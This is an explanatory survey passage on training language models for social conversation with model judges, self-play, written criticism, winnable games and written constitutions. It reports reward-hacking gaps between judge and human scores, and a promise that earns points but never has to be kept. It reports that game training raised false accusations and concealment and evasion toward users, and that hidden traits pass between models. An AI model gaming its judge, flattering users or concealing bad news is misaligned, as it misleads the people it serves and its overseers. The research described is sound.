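3. GPT-4 reads the conversations and scores from 0 to 10 how far each character achieved its goal.
4. The researchers keep the high-scoring performances and fine-tune the learner on them.

Mistral 7B first learned from conversations in which GPT-4 played both characters. It then played both characters itself and learned from its best attempts. On 90 new tasks, its average score rose from 5.07 to 7.62, the same as GPT-4's.

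On the 14 hardest tasks, GPT-4 rated the trained model almost as highly as itself, 5.71 to 5.89, but human raters put the trained model nearly a full point behind, 4.29 to 5.25. The practice still helped, since human raters scored the trained model about two points higher than the original Mistral for believability and for its effect on the relationship.

Selecting replies by score can create this kind of gap. For example, an honest reply might deserve a 6 and get a 6, while a slick one deserves a 5 but gets a 7. Keeping the slick reply raises the judge's score by a point but lowers the real quality by a point. The more conversations a model tries, the more replies it will produce that the judge overrates.

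### Better scoring with the same kind of judge

A score for a whole conversation also doesn't show which remarks helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had GPT-4o go back over each finished conversation and give every remark a credit $A_t$ between 0 and 1. The reward for the remark is

$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where $G$ is the score for the whole conversation. If that score is 8, a remark with a credit of 0.75 earns 6. The team scored remarks in this way for their contribution to the goal, to the relationship and to what the characters learned, then averaged the three after putting them on a common scale. These were the resulting scores for achieving goals:

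| Training | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Rewards for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People ranked the three methods in the same order as GPT-4o did, but the scores they gave rose only about half as much from the first method to the last (0.48 points against 0.97). Adding the rewards for relationship and knowledge raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 points but people's by only 0.09.

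Yu and colleagues argue that their model wasn't reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in the scoring, because it kept its advantage under five different judge models. But different models can make the same mistakes. In tests for *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), even the strongest judge's ratings, from Claude Opus 4.5, had a correlation with people's ratings of only 0.34 for a reply's intention and 0.35 for its style, though the check used only 50 samples. *SocialArena* (2026) describes a similar test with 152 samples, in which individual people matched the experts' verdict 84% of the time and every model judge did substantially worse.

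In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single model play every character in a conversation and learn from the scores GPT-5 gave at the end. GPT-5 also judged that the model had become more empathetic and more willing to compromise. In one example, a character who wants fried chicken promises his health-conscious friend a trip to a salad bar the next day. The promise earns points for compromise. A real friend would remember it, but each character gets at most five turns, so he never has to keep it.

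Another option is to use the simulated partner's feedback instead of a judge's. *PB-GRPO*, a method from Amazon, rewards a model for satisfying simulated users with different personalities. This has the same problem as thumbs-up ratings, since users may be satisfied just because the model flattered them.

### Learning from criticism

*Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds written criticism to scores, because a model can't learn from a low score alone what it did wrong. The researchers built three simulated societies, each with 100 language-model agents. An agent answers a contentious question, its neighbours rate the answer and explain their ratings, and the agent revises its answer. Observer models then score the answers.

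From these exchanges the team made 169,000 training examples. A small model learned to imitate the best answers, then to write the criticism, and finally to use criticism to improve a bad answer. For the first and last of these stages, the loss was

$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_i \max\big(J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\; 0\big)$$

Here $J_{\text{best}}$ is the ordinary loss on the best-rated answer, $J_i$ is the loss on a worse one, and the two $r$ terms are their ratings. The sum adds a penalty until the worse answer is less likely than the best one by a required margin. This margin grows in proportion to the difference in ratings, at a rate set by $M$, so an answer rated five points lower needs five times the margin of an answer rated one point lower. The team set $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty, to 0.2.

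Human raters scored the trained model's answers 7.35 out of 10, up from 5.49. The improvement was much larger when the researchers tried to mislead the model by adding a bad answer to the end of the question. The score then rose from 2.52 to 8.23, but only to 6.59 without the last stage of training. Practice in correcting bad answers evidently helped the model avoid continuing them.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to teaching repair. But the critics are language models too, and if they share a prejudice, the agent learns to give in to it. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that such simulations treat social norms as fixed and may mainly reflect mainstream values.

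### Games with a winner

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on games whose rules decide who wins, so training didn't need a judge. In Werewolves, for example, villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves and vote them out. The model first imitated winning players and then learned from its own wins and losses. Its win rate against a stronger model rose from 33% to 81% in the three games it trained on, and from 39% to 54% in three new ones.

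Players on the majority side learned some good habits, such as sharing what they knew and coordinating their votes. But after learning from wins and losses, players with something to hide accused people they knew to be innocent in 34% of their speeches, up from 22%.

Some of this carried over to a test outside the games, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. After the full game training, outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, but concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%, so the model became harder to catch without becoming more truthful.

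At one point, the model was nearly copying another player in about half of its speeches, and a model judge found it less believable. No people took part in the games, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to an ally who kept repeating them. The bigger limitation is that most social situations have no winner. *SocialGym* (2026), which describes the collection of games that He's team used, gives settling a disagreement and building long-term trust as examples of what game scores can't capture.

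### When to say nothing in a group

A chatbot in a group chat has to decide whether to reply. When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it said it had taught the model when to respond and when to stay quiet, but its announcement didn't explain how.

Published research offers little help with teaching AI systems when not to speak. Jiang and colleagues simulated conversations in which all the characters speak at once in every turn, and they left this problem for future work.

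One way to teach restraint would be to treat silence as a possible action and to penalise unwelcome replies. If a welcome reply earns 1 point, an unwelcome one costs $c$ points and silence earns nothing, a model with a probability $q$ of being welcome should speak only when

$$q > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If an unwelcome reply loses 3 points, the model should reply only when it estimates a more than 75% chance that the reply will be welcome. The difficulty is choosing the penalty $c$, which is presumably higher among friends discussing a funeral than among colleagues choosing a restaurant.

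Ordinary group chats contain plenty of examples of when people reply and when they stay silent. If five friends write 20 messages each, each friend has 80 messages from the others to answer or ignore. But the chat log doesn't show why someone stayed silent, which may have been out of tact or because they were asleep. And a chatbot that had learned when to speak could still ignore a group's customs when it spoke.

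### Describing a good character

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character and values Anthropic wants its chatbot to have. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "our formal framework for model behavior".

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is more than 35,000 tokens long, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). Before Anthropic published it in January 2026, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite much of an earlier version, which the model had learned in training rather than from its system prompt. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank replies, and that the document relies more on principles than on rigid rules.

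Such a document can set a higher standard than most people meet. Under the January version, Claude should avoid even the white lies that people tell to spare each other's feelings. A model that only imitates people would seldom meet that standard, since in the earlier example only 15% of people gently told their friend the truth about the bad poem. But if the model drafts 20 replies, each with a 15% chance of being gentle and true, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be ($1 - 0.85^{20} \approx 0.96$). A judge that follows the document can pick out that reply, and training can then make the model usually reply that way.

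The document states which habits to keep, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be determined from behaviour alone. The habits themselves still come from ordinary conversation, since the gentle reply was available only because some people in the data had written one like it.

It also gives a few people a lot of influence. Askell wrote most of the constitution, although many others contributed, including several Claude models. A reader in Tehran may disagree with her about when frankness becomes rude. And if a model does the ranking, it can misjudge a conversation, as the judges in Sotopia did, however good the constitution is.

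### What the writer model passes on

When one model writes the training data for many others, they learn its manners. SODA's vocabulary is more varied than that of the human-written sets, so the sameness is more likely to be in how people treat each other than in the words they use. GPT-3.5 wrote both Madeleine and her coach, along with a million other characters. Another coach might have told her to stop skipping practice, and a group of 800 paid workers would probably have included someone who would say that.

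The writer's faults can spread in the same way. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may pass on its social biases, since it writes the tasks, acts as the expert and scores the results. Developers can look for slurs or flattery in such data and remove them, but some traits leave no sign in the data that developers could find.

Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models can pick up violent tendencies from another model's data even when it contains no reference to violence. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In one of their experiments, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers with no discernible reference to owls, and a second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls.

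The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model, probably because training a model to match a near-copy's output also pulls its other internal settings towards the copy's. The effect is therefore a particular concern when a model practises with itself, or when a company's current assistant writes examples for a successor built on the same base. If the current assistant flatters people, its successor might learn to do so even from dialogues that contain no flattery.

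Using a model from a different family to write the conversations should largely avoid the hidden transfer. Liu and colleagues kept the model they were training out of their simulated society for a related reason. They wanted to avoid model collapse, in which models that learn from their own output gradually lose variety. But a different model will have visible habits of its own, which the developer still has to filter out.
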